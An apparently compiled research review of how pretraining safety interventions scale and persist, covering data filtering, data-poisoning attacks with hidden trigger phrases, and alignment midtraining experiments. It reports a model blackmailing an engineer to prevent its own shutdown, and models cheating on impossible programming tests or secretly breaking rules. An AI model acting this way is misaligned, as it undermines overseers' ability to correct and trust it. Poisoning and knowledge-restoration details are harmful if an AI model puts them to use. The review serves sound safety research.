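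So both sides of the original dispute were partly right. Some jumps are products of scoring, while others are real changes within a single model, and the probability that a given run makes such a change varies smoothly with size. Safety experiments can therefore mistake chance differences between runs for effects of an intervention. Suppose that an ability appears in half of all runs at a certain size. If a team trains one model with an intervention and one without, the two will differ in that ability half of the time even if the intervention does nothing. The risk is greatest near a threshold, where a team with a limited budget is likely to be working if it trains the smallest model that shows the behaviour.

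Irregular trends are common. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, scores jumped, fell, rose and fell again, or followed no clear trend. A different setup could also change the pattern on the same test. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reviews this literature and concludes that careful scoring reduces the irregularity without eliminating it. The team's own experiments also found that small models are much more sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which is another reason to distrust a disappointing result from a small model. The team could not see the trend with 16 combinations of settings per model size, but it became clear with 256.

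### Removing a subject from models of different sizes

The best evidence that a safety intervention becomes stronger with size comes from Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to prevent them from learning medicine without harming their knowledge of biology. One version of the filter removed whole documents. Another replaced each medical token with a placeholder that the model was never trained to predict, so the model could still learn from the rest of a document that mentioned medicine only in passing.

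To compare sizes, they took each filtered model's loss on medical articles and calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

slowdown = compute of the filtered model ÷ compute of an unfiltered model with the same medical loss

A slowdown of 10 means that nine-tenths of the compute added nothing to the model's medical ability. The slowdown grew with model size for every version of the filter, and for the largest models it reached about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal.

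The 7,000-fold figure is less certain than the trend. Rathi and Radford followed the usual rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, so their largest model took only about 870 times as much compute as their smallest. An unfiltered model with 1/7,000 of the largest model's compute would be smaller than any they trained, so they must have extended the trend line below their smallest model or used results from early in training.

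The filter affected exam scores as well as the loss. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Rathi and Radford could run this check only at 1.8 billion parameters, because their smaller models, even without a filter, were too weak for the exams to show whether filtering did anything. Even at that size, they had to train on educational web pages, because models trained on ordinary web text scored poorly. The filter's effect on the loss, by contrast, was visible at every size.

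Rathi and Radford state that they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous abilities because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to give a signal on those abilities. By the standard formula for training compute, one of their 1.8-billion-parameter models took about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which costs about $550 at 40% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour. The trend was therefore cheap to measure, but testing whether it also holds for dangerous abilities would take models capable enough to have them.

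They also tested how hard it was to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. Larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining compute, so by this measure every safeguard weakened with size. The decline was steepest for RMU, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on an unwanted subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to undo token removal as to undo RMU, but only 1.5 times as many to undo document filtering. Comparing the methods only on small models would have understated the advantage of filtering.

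All of this could reverse at larger sizes. Rathi and Radford suggest that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages the filter misses, or from examples it finds with a search tool. *Deep Ignorance* provides a hint of the second possibility, because its filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract.

### Why quality filters lose their value

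A second study of filtering seems to suggest the opposite. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested the filters that developers use to improve a model by removing web pages that are repetitive, badly written or not in English. The strictest filter kept only about 2% of the text. The team trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with and without the filters.

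The unfiltered text gave the worst results at low compute but the best at high compute, provided that the model had at least 330 million parameters and went through the data enough times. With the smallest model, unfiltered text looked unlikely ever to overtake most of the filtered versions. Even adding documents with all their words in random order eventually improved the results of a 330-million-parameter model, perhaps because such documents still show which words occur together.

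Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto estimate that, for a full archive of 240 trillion tokens, training on unfiltered text would start to outperform training on text selected by a standard filter at about 10³⁰ FLOP, or about a thousand times the reported compute of GPT-6 Astra. If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year, developers would reach that level in a little over four years. However, the estimate is a long extrapolation from samples of at most 10 billion tokens.

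Safety filters will not necessarily stop working too. Mohri and colleagues studied quality filters, which remove text that should teach the model little, and measured the loss on general text. Rathi and Radford studied safety filters, which remove text that teaches a particular subject well, and measured the loss on that subject. The two results are compatible and may well have the same cause. A larger model can learn more from any given text, so removing that text also reduces its learning more. This is a drawback in a quality filter, but it is what a safety filter is meant to do.

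The quality results suggest two risks for safety filtering. If large models can learn from shuffled words, they may also learn from the scattered text on a forbidden subject that a filter misses, which is the reversal that Rathi and Radford worry about. A crude filter that also removes a lot of harmless text may harm a large model's general ability more than a small one's. Neither study tested these possibilities directly.

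### Poisoned documents

Attackers can also poison pretraining data by publishing web pages designed to give any model trained on them a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the corpus. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption they would be harder to attack.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The poisoned documents taught the models a harmless hidden behaviour, producing gibberish after the trigger phrase. The number of poisoned documents needed was small and stayed nearly constant, although the largest models trained on more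 than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The result is unusually solid for a pretraining experiment because the team trained 72 models, with three seeds for every combination of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents.

Whether this counts as dependence on size depends partly on the unit. The number of documents needed hardly changed, but their share of the corpus fell more than twentyfold. An attacker cares about the number, and a larger corpus gives more opportunities to insert the same few pages. An experiment at a single size could not have shown whether the attack needs a roughly fixed number of documents or a fixed percentage of the corpus.

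Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour survives realistic post-training, or whether more complicated behaviours need more documents. They cite some evidence that model size could matter for these questions. One earlier study found larger models more susceptible to poisoned data, and another found that hidden behaviours were more likely to persist in larger models, though those behaviours were not introduced during pretraining.

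### Demonstrated and suspected dependence

Researchers have measured how a few safety-relevant effects change over a range of sizes:

| Effect | Model sizes (parameters) | Change as size increases |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge lost by filtering out medicine | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Grows |
| Performance lost by filtering out viral proteins | 8 million to 3 billion | Grows |
| Fine-tuning needed to restore medical knowledge, relative to pretraining | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Falls, fastest for RMU |
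| Benefit of quality filters, with repeated passes over the data | 15 million to 7 billion | Shrinks, then reverses |
| Number of poisoned documents needed | 600 million to 13 billion | Hardly changes |

Even the largest poisoning run used only about 2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 25,000 times less than Grok 4. These trends are well supported within the ranges tested, but extending them to the frontier is a guess. That guess is more likely to be right for poisoning, where the same rule held in repeated runs across a 20-fold range, than for filtering, where there is a specific reason to expect a reversal.

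Nobody has measured how most model behaviors change with size. Tice and colleagues tested documents about well-behaved AI at 6.9 billion parameters, and Sam and colleagues tested the timing of safety data at 1.7 billion. Each used a single model size, so their results don't show whether either effect grows or fades in larger models. Deliberate deception, pretending to be aligned during training and sabotage of long tasks very probably depend on size, because a model needs considerable ability to do any of them. It is unknown whether changing pretraining would make a model with that ability more or less likely to do them.

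Researchers could narrow some of these gaps with little extra compute. Halving both the parameters and the training tokens cuts the compute to a quarter, so repeating an experiment at two successively smaller sizes takes only about 30% more compute. That would have been enough to show whether the effect of documents about well-behaved AI grew or shrank with the size of the run, as long as the smaller models still scored above chance on the test.

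## Does a pretraining intervention survive the training that follows?

Developers rarely deploy base models as products, so a pretraining intervention is useful mainly if its effect lasts through fine-tuning and RL. Published experiments suggest that some effects last, mostly on tests that resemble the text added in training. In the experiment closest to a real development pipeline, the added text made almost no consistent difference to how the finished model behaved in conversation or as an agent carrying out multi-step tasks with software tools.

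### How the stages interact

Fine-tuning teaches a model what to write in the kinds of conversation its examples cover. A tendency from pretraining can disappear in those conversations but remain in others. RL depends more directly on what the model already does, because it cannot reward a behaviour that never occurs.

A simplified model shows why the starting point matters. Suppose that cheating on a task scores better than honest work, and that RL multiplies the odds of cheating by some factor *k*:

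odds of cheating after RL = *k* × odds of cheating before RL

If the model cheats in 1% of its attempts before RL and *k* is 100, RL raises that rate to about 50%. If a pretraining intervention had cut the starting rate to 0.01%, the same RL would raise it to only 1%. But *k* grows as RL continues, and at 10,000 the second model would also reach about 50%. A low starting rate therefore only delays the problem, unless it is so low that the model never cheats during RL.

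Experimental evidence supports such a threshold, though for ability rather than safety. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained 100-million-parameter models on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Most of the pretraining problems used one kind of story. A small share used a second kind, always with very easy arithmetic. RL then covered both kinds equally. It taught the models to solve harder problems of the second kind when that kind had made up 1% of pretraining, but not when it had made up 0.1% or less.

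RL created new ability only on problems harder than those in pretraining. On these, it raised the share of problems that a model could solve at least once in 128 attempts, most reliably when the RL tasks were just beyond what the model could usually do. On problems as hard as those in pretraining, it raised only the success rate on a single attempt. For the same compute, midtraining followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

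Nobody knows whether honesty behaves like arithmetic in this respect. AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, thinks pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's alignment and expects post-training to matter much more. Geodesic Research, which has done much of the work on documents about AI behaviour, now thinks that long RL training on difficult tasks may be the most important source of misalignment. It still hopes that a good enough starting point would keep a model from learning bad behaviour during RL.

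### OpenAI's experiment

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests this hope. A team led by Tomek Korbak started from a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' published documents about well-behaved AI, or about 340 million tokens. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents about badly behaved AI, and a third copy skipped this stage.

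All three models then went through the same fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. The team left out safety training because it could have strengthened or masked the effect of the documents. The finished models did not differ significantly in general ability.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Two-option questions with matching documents | Good examples best, no documents second, bad examples worst |
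| Two-option textbook questions | Smaller gap |
| Seven chat tests | Good and bad examples similar on five; both at least as good as no documents on all seven |
| Agent tests | No significant difference on average |

The chat tests included real ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI selected because they tended to elicit deception. The model wrote the next reply, and another model checked its reasoning for signs of deception. Some of the agent tests gave the model opportunities to break rules secretly. Others set programming problems with impossible requirements, so the model could pass only by cheating.

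Some results were the opposite of those expected. On a set of difficult moral and practical dilemmas, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI did better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have made alignment more salient to the model. But the third model was also trained on 340 million fewer tokens. A fourth model trained on unrelated text would have shown whether the subject of the documents mattered. Each model was also trained only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

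### What the negative result shows

The lack of a difference in realistic tests has two possible explanations. RL may have erased a broad effect, or the effect may never have extended beyond situations like those in the documents. OpenAI's summary mentions both, but the second fits the two-option scores better. These scores stayed level or fell slightly during RL for the models with good examples and the models with no documents, and the expected gap remained at the end, so RL evidently did not erase everything the models had learned from the documents.

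The experiment also tested only one version of the idea. All the documents described fictional AI systems choosing between a good and a bad action, and OpenAI added them after pretraining. Tice and colleagues trained the model that got good examples throughout on 5.5 billion tokens of them, about 16 times as many as OpenAI used. OpenAI acknowledges that more data, different data or an earlier start might work better. It chose midtraining because developers can test a change there with less risk, which makes them more likely to adopt it.

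Late insertion alone is not a very convincing explanation, because in the small models, good examples added at the very end of base training had worked almost as well as those added throughout. Examples spread across midtraining did worse, with 24% misaligned answers after post-training, though this was still fewer than the unfiltered model's 35%. There is no obvious reason for the middle option to be the worst, and with one run per arm, the result may be chance.

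The lack of safety training in OpenAI's experiment is a more serious limitation. Tice and colleagues included about 150,000 safety examples in fine-tuning. If documents about good behaviour work mainly by helping a model learn from such examples, OpenAI's experiment could not have detected the effect. OpenAI's three models also gave far fewer misaligned answers to the two-option questions than the small models had, which left less room for improvement.

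A developer therefore has good reason to expect little from adding these documents late in training. But the result provides little evidence about adding them throughout pretraining. Tice and colleagues did this, but without the RL that OpenAI used, so neither tested the two together, which is the combination that matters most for frontier models.

### Persistence in the small models

Tice and colleagues also found weaker effects on tests that were less like the training text. Post-training reduced the benefit of good examples on the matching questions from 36 percentage points to between 22 and 29, depending on the instructions in the prompt. It reduced the benefit of removing discussion of AI from 14 points to between 4 and 10. The good examples had also lowered the base model's scores on questionnaires for traits such as manipulativeness, but post-training removed most of the differences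 between models in these scores.

A safeguard can also seem to survive post-training and then fail when someone trains the model further. In an early version of the study, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their finished models on about 120 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice and programming questions. The unfiltered model and the one trained on bad examples returned to the misalignment rates they had before post-training, while the model trained on good examples stayed aligned. The team concluded that good pretraining provides a backup safeguard when the effects of post-training wear off.

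The pattern disappeared when the team repeated the test with 728 million tokens. Every model stayed close to its rate at the end of post-training, and the team wrote that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves". It is good news that ordinary fine-tuning did not bring bad tendencies back, but the new result also removed the evidence that pretraining protects a model after post-training has failed. The test with narrowly bad advice showed no such protection either.

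### Anthropic's "Teaching Claude Why"

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give a more encouraging account from another developer, Anthropic, in *Teaching Claude Why*. They studied fictional scenarios in which a model can do something seriously wrong to reach its goal or avoid replacement. In the best-known scenario, the model can blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's shorter version of the work, *Teaching Claude why*.

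Kutasov and colleagues attribute the misbehaviour mostly to pretraining. At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations without tools, and they think that in unfamiliar situations the model reverted to behaviour learned from pretraining text about AI, including science fiction. When they ran a reduced form of safety-focused post-training on a smaller model, its misbehaviour decreased only slightly before levelling off. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. Both observations fit the idea that fine-tuning had suppressed the old tendency in familiar settings without replacing it.

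To change that tendency, the team trained base models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants the model to have, and on stories in which an AI behaves admirably and explains its reasons. A large mixture of both kinds of text reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

They then tested whether such gains last through RL, starting from four versions of a small Claude model. One had only generic fine-tuning. The other three were first trained on the constitution documents and then fine-tuned on different data. All four went through RL on tasks that reward harmless behaviour, and the versions that were better aligned before RL were still better aligned after it.

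This was a fairly easy test of persistence, because the RL rewarded the same kind of behaviour that the documents encouraged. OpenAI's RL rewarded correct answers instead. A harder test would use tasks where cheating earns a higher score, and Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat there. Another Anthropic project, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, did not test whether its alignment gains last through extensive RL on other tasks.

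The two companies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In OpenAI's chat tests, which included a slightly adapted version of the blackmail scenario, documents with good examples worked better on that scenario than documents with bad ones, and both worked substantially better than no documents. The companies disagree about how far the benefit spreads, since Anthropic also saw improvement on a broader automated assessment. This may be because Anthropic's documents described the character its model was supposed to have, whereas OpenAI's were about other AI systems. OpenAI lists documents about a model's own intended behaviour as an option it has not yet tried.

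Anthropic's released models provide weaker evidence than these experiments. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, but Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios, and it made several changes to safety training at once for later models.

Geodesic Research complains that the study includes no RL designed to push a model towards misbehaviour and too little detail for anyone to replicate it. The complaint seems fair. Kutasov and colleagues describe how they generated some of their data but acknowledge that the results may depend on undocumented details of Anthropic's training.

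### When later examples point the other way

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tried to test the general idea without a developer's help. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, others on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew, and a control group on the same amount of unrelated text. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the choices differed.

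Midtraining on 190 million tokens had a strong effect on GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 110 billion parameters. The model trained on text about the charter followed it 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when the team replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with cases where the dispatcher chose the cheapest crew instead of following the charter. The model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and stated a preference for following rules over making a profit, so an ordinary conversation would not have revealed the change.

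RL also weakened the effect, at least when the model answered without reasoning first. In another open-weight model, the documents increased charter-following by 34% after fine-tuning on examples, but by only 8% after RL on the same ambiguous task. When the model could reason before answering, RL reduced the benefit only slightly. The model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and still chose the cheapest crew.

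The team also tested rules that appeared in the midtraining documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. The documents increased GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with these rules from 19% to 53%, which is still far from reliable. A model with 27 billion parameters improved only from 26% to 37%. These results matter because midtraining is attractive mainly because it might cover situations nobody thought to demonstrate later.

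An invented shipping task is much simpler than a developer's training process, and most conditions used a single seed. A model may also give up an arbitrary rule about crews more easily than a general aversion to harming people. But a real developer's post-training data covers millions of situations, and some of it will probably reward behaviour that conflicts with the intended character. If 2% is enough to reverse an effect, developers need to check the later data as carefully as the documents.

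### What outsiders can reproduce

Outside researchers can now reproduce the basic sequence of midtraining, fine-tuning and RL. Baines and colleagues used public data for the instruction-following stage. *PRISM* (2026) covers midtraining and its interaction with RL in seven open-weight base models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, though it concerns mathematics, programming and science rather than safety. By the standard formula, training a 27-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens costs less than $100 in computing, even if mixing in ordinary text doubles the total. Realistic RL on a capable model is the expensive part.

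Geodesic Research plans to do this with Nemotron 3 Super, an open-weight model with 120 billion parameters that it considers roughly as capable as o4-mini. The group will add documents and fine-tuning examples, then apply RL on agent tasks to see which starting points resist misalignment. It has stopped doing full pretraining runs, partly because developers told it they could adopt a midtraining change more easily.

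This approach gives up some control over the earlier stages. An open-weight base model may already have been through midtraining by its developer, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that differences in midtraining are a likely reason why Alibaba's Qwen models respond better to RL than Meta's Llama models. An outsider who starts from one of these models cannot undo that training or test the same intervention from the beginning of pretraining.

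The later stages of frontier training remain mostly private. Outsiders lack the developers' RL tasks and scoring rules, the proportions of safety and capability data, and the user conversations that made one of OpenAI's tests realistic. Baines and colleagues copied public midtraining methods and expect that developers have better ones. So if an outside replication fails, researchers cannot easily tell whether the intervention is fragile or they left out something that made it work.

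## How far can cheaper experiments stand in for large pretraining runs?

Outside researchers have four main ways to avoid paying for a large pretraining run. They can continue training an existing model, put several experiments into one run, extrapolate from a series of small models, or study models that other groups have released. These methods work well for many questions about adding text to a model's training, but much less well for questions about what a large model would be like if it had never been trained on certain text, or if its training had included certain values from the start.

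### Continuing the training of an existing model

When Geodesic Research first asked for seed funding on Manifund, it planned to specialise in pretraining. It had about $500,000 worth of H100 time from the UK AI Security Institute for the first quarter of 2026. At $2 per GPU-hour, that was enough to train about 12 more models like those in *Alignment Pretraining*. But Geodesic saw a serious risk that its results would not hold in larger models, and training a dozen more small models would have done little to show whether they would.

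Geodesic Research has since moved away from full pretraining, citing advice from developers that midtraining changes are easier to adopt. It also says that midtraining had worked in its own experiments and that starting from existing base models let it work with much more capable ones. Kyle O'Brien, a founding member of its technical staff, has said that with the team's budget, training from scratch meant using simple models.

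Geodesic now mostly uses Nemotron 3 Super, which anyone can download for free. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the model was pretrained on 25 trillion tokens, using 12 billion of its 120 billion parameters for each token. By the standard formula, that took about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 80 times as much as one of Geodesic's own 6.9-billion-parameter models.

In the first large experiment on this model, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to keep it from becoming generally misaligned when fine-tuned on data that contains bad behaviour. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary and trained the model on synthetic documents about a research mode marked by that token. The documents say that AI systems misbehave in this mode and behave normally outside it. The team then fine-tuned the model on dangerous medical, financial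 and sports advice, with a prompt that placed it in the research mode, and tested it without that prompt.

The midtrained model gave misaligned answers to 21% of new questions of the same kind, compared with 49% for a model trained without the documents. On six broader tests, the rates were 17% and 41%. A much simpler method, which skips midtraining and instructs the model during fine-tuning to give harmful advice, did better on the similar questions and about as well on the broader tests. Ordinary words could also partly trigger the midtrained model's special mode. Telling the model that it was "in quarantine mode", without using the token, raised its rates to 51% on the similar questions and 37% on the broader tests.

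Midtraining used 600 million tokens, half from synthetic documents and half from text already seen in pretraining. That is about 1/42,000 of the original run. At 40% utilisation it would take 30 H100-hours, or $60. The real cost was probably several times higher because a model of this size is hard to run efficiently, and fine-tuning was an additional cost. But it was low enough for the team to train nine versions, with between 10 million and 1.8 billion tokens of synthetic documents. Misalignment fell as the amount of synthetic documents increased to 300 million tokens, then rose again, from 26% to 38% on the narrower test. Few outside groups could afford nine full pretraining runs to look for such a pattern.

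O'Brien has noticed that safety researchers often don't repeat text from a model's earlier training, and that their models then become incoherent or lose what they had learned. To repeat it properly, researchers need to know roughly what the model was trained on, which is one reason to choose a base model whose developer has published its data.

Continued training starts from a finished base model, so it cannot change what the model read during pretraining. Further training can suppress the model's knowledge of pathogens, but the experiments with filtered data showed that an attacker can restore suppressed knowledge much more easily than teach a model what it never learned. Researchers also cannot use continued training to answer Sam and colleagues' question about when in pretraining to introduce safety data, because pretraining is already over.

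### Is late exposure as good as early exposure?

Geodesic's first reason for changing its method is based on one comparison in experiments by Tice and colleagues. Adding documents about well-behaved AI only at the very end of base training worked almost as well as adding them throughout, and used a tenth of the synthetic text. If that held generally, researchers could study most additions to pretraining data by continuing to train an existing model.

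A newer study, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on this. The researchers had a language model write comments, averaging 53 tokens, on about 10% of the documents in a pretraining corpus. Each comment judged the document in the first person according to a written set of values. They trained one 3-billion-parameter model with the comments included throughout its 500 billion tokens of pretraining, and another with the comments included only in the final stage. Both were trained to predict exactly the same tokens in total, so the comparison separates the effect of timing from that of dose, which the experiment by Sam and colleagues could not do.

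After identical fine-tuning, the model with early comments followed the written values more faithfully than the model with late comments. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training, it chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often. The model with late comments did no better on these dilemmas than a model that had seen no comments in pretraining. But late comments made the model at least as resistant as early ones did to prompts designed to trick it into answering harmful requests.

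The two studies used different tests, which may explain the disagreement. Tice and colleagues mostly asked about situations that resembled the added documents, and a late dose may well be enough to teach a model how to handle those. Minder and colleagues' dilemmas required the model to apply values more broadly. OpenAI's midtraining experiment also fits this explanation, since late documents changed little outside similar questions. But Minder and colleagues trained one seed per arm and measured the probabilities of fixed options instead of letting the model act. The advantage on the dilemmas also disappeared when they fine-tuned on ordinary assistant answers instead of answers written in the same voice as the comments. They did not test whether the advantage survives RL.

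Midtraining is still a sensible choice for a group that wants developers to use its methods. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes midtraining Gemini 3 Flash on documents about the traits it should have, so Anthropic is not the only large developer working at this stage. But a failure in midtraining is weak evidence that the same text would fail if it were used from the start of pretraining.

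### Many experiments in one run

A model learns about thousands of unrelated subjects in one pretraining run, so researchers may be able to change the training data on several of them at once and measure each effect separately. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) tried this with ten experiments in *Train Once, Answer All*. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an openly developed model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens, and also trained versions with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters.

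| Experiment | What the team changed or tracked | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge acquisition | Facts about invented people and things | 26 million |
| Mathematical reasoning | Synthetic school problems | 180 million |
| Benchmark contamination | Answers to test questions | 106 million |
| Memorisation patterns | Random and rare strings that reveal memorisation | 246 million |
| Verbatim memorisation | Whether the model can complete texts it never saw word for word | 1.1 billion |
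| Watermarks | Noise added to the model's input, to trace data later | 210 million |
| Poisoning | Trigger phrases that make the model misbehave | 235 million |
| Forgetting curves | How fast the model forgets a batch of text | 19 million |
| MUSE-News | News text from a test of unlearning | 152 million |
| Random replacements | Ordinary text swapped for other ordinary text | 1.5 billion |

Together the experiments changed 1.8% of the training data. The original OLMo-2-1B served as the control, so the team didn't have to pay to train one. At 40% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, the 1.5-billion-parameter run would cost about $2,700, and ten separate runs would cost about $27,000. The changes did little harm to the model's general performance. The modified model answered 55.2% of 10,000 unrelated test questions correctly, compared with 55.5% for the original.

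The method works only if no experiment affects the result of another. Formally, the outcome of experiment *i* must have the same probability distribution whether it runs alone or alongside any set of the others. Checking every combination of ten experiments would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 training runs, so Bordt and Pawelczyk devised a test that takes little compute and can be run before pretraining. They trained a checkpoint of the original model for a few steps on text that included a high dose (about 1%) of one experiment's data, then measured the outcomes of all ten experiments. They repeated this for each experiment's data in turn, and once for all the data together.

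The researchers first checked that the test could detect interference by applying it to standard benchmarks, where they expected to find some. Training on the answers to an easy science exam raised the score on a harder one by 6.2 points. They found no significant interference among the ten experiments, although the test did not suit the one on verbatim memorisation. The test uses only a few steps of training, so it could also miss an interaction that builds up slowly over a whole run. It is therefore reassuring that all five of the experiments that repeated earlier studies gave the same broad results as the originals.

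*Hubble* (2025), a set of models for studying memorisation, uses the same idea at a larger scale. The team inserted passages related to copyright, privacy and benchmark questions into the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, trained on up to 500 billion tokens. They checked for interference more directly, by training three smaller models with only one class of insertion each. They also inserted each benchmark question 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random, so that within a single model the questions it never saw served as a control for the ones it did.

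Many safety experiments cannot share a pretraining run. Bordt and Pawelczyk warn against combining experiments that change a large share of the data or that target similar behaviour. The strong biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed over 8% of web documents, and the comments in the study by Minder and colleagues affected 10% of the corpus. Documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AI make up a much smaller share of the data, but training one model on both would show only their combined effect. An experiment that changes the training objective is also hard to combine with others, because the change affects everything the model learns.

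Randomising which material goes into one model's training data doesn't help researchers study broad behaviour. A researcher can insert a thousand facts and leave out a thousand others, but a model has only one general tendency to deceive, so any comparison needs a second model. Sharing a training run between experiments suits narrow insertions, such as poisoned documents with different trigger phrases or small bodies of invented knowledge.

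### Extrapolating from a scaling ladder

A scaling ladder is a series of models of increasing size, trained the same way, with a control arm at each size. Researchers measure the effect of an intervention at each size and extrapolate the trend to a larger model they can't afford to train. The resulting estimate depends heavily on the shape of the trend.

Suppose that an intervention reduces misaligned answers by 20 percentage points at 1 billion parameters, 16 points at 3 billion and 12.8 points at 9 billion. One reading is that the effect shrinks by a fifth each time the model triples in size:

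effect after *n* triplings = 20 × 0.8ⁿ

Another is that it loses a fixed number of points each time. The best-fitting straight line loses 3.6 points per tripling.

| Parameters | Measured effect | Shrinks by a fifth | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20.0 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| 3 billion | 16.0 | 16.0 | 16.3 |
| 9 billion | 12.8 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| 27 billion | – | 10.2 | 9.1 |
| 81 billion | – | 8.2 | 5.5 |
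| 243 billion | – | 6.6 | 1.9 |

The line comes within 0.3 points of all three measurements, and no realistic safety test is precise enough to rule it out. But at 243 billion parameters, one curve predicts a useful effect of about 6.6 points and the other about 1.9. The line reaches zero at around 430 billion parameters, and beyond that it predicts that the intervention does harm.

Random error makes this worse. If each measured effect has a standard error of 1 point, the straight-line prediction at 243 billion parameters has a standard error of √(1/3 + 4²/2), or about 2.9 points, even if the true relationship is a straight line. With training tokens in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so the three rungs together use about 1/650 as much as the large run. A fourth rung at 27 billion parameters would use eight times as much compute as the first three combined,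 but the two predictions still differ by only 1.2 points at that size.

Real ladders have had some success in predicting pretraining loss. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues fitted a trend to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and could predict the loss of a model with 268 million, about one order of magnitude larger. Beyond that, trends fitted to different samples of the same runs diverged. Small models are cheap enough for researchers to measure very well, since one run with a billion parameters costs as much as 64 runs with 134 million, or about 65,000 runs with 4 million.

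Even with careful measurements, predictions for larger models depended on which curve the team fitted. They compared two places in a network to put the layers that rescale its internal values. The design that did worse at the sizes they tested was predicted to overtake the other eventually if each design could have its own lowest achievable loss, but not if both were assumed to have the same one. The team preferred the other design, partly because it was easier to tune and had done better in their tests.

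Safety interventions are harder to extrapolate than this. Most of them change the training data, and *Small-Scale Experiments* explicitly covers only changes to the model with the data held fixed. Two models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities only if they learned from the same text. Safety researchers also usually measure an intervention's effect as the difference between two test scores, and Lourie and colleagues found that such scores are irregular even in ordinary training.

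Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Their experiment is the best existing test of how a safety intervention scales, largely because they measured this trend by loss on medical text rather than by test scores. Bordt and Pawelczyk also found that most of their insertions had stronger effects on larger models, though even their smallest model revealed its prompt when given the trigger phrase.

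Experiments on small models can also miss an effect that is large in bigger ones. Minder and colleagues trained every arm at two sizes, 1.7 billion parameters with 100 billion tokens and 3 billion with 500 billion. Early comments beat late ones on the dilemmas by about 4 points at the smaller size and 19 at the larger. Their advantage over no comments grew from about 2 points to 18. A team that could pay only for the smaller models, at around $1,400 each, would probably have concluded that the comments did not improve this kind of judgement. One seed per arm and two sizes are too little evidence to extend the trend to a third size, but the results do show that a small effect in small models is a poor reason to abandon an idea.

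The settings in a ladder of experiments also have to be tuned for each model size, because bad settings can look like an effect of size. O'Brien and colleagues repeated their inoculation experiment on Nemotron models with 30 and 550 billion parameters. Inoculation did not work consistently on the smaller model, and on the larger one it reduced misalignment only on the broader tests. The method worked best at 120 billion parameters, probably because that was the only size at which the team had tuned the amount and type of data.

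Ladders are therefore better at showing the direction of a trend than at predicting its value at much larger scales. Three rungs with several seeds each can show fairly cheaply that an effect is fading, which would be useful to know before paying for a larger run, but they can't show whether 2 or 7 points will be left at the frontier.

### Studying models that others have released

Some groups publish a model's training data, code and checkpoints along with its final parameters. Other researchers can then follow how a behaviour develops during pretraining and search the data for text that might have caused it. They pay only to run the checkpoints, which costs very little compared with training. Baherwani and colleagues used published checkpoints to study sudden improvements across dozens of Pythia models.

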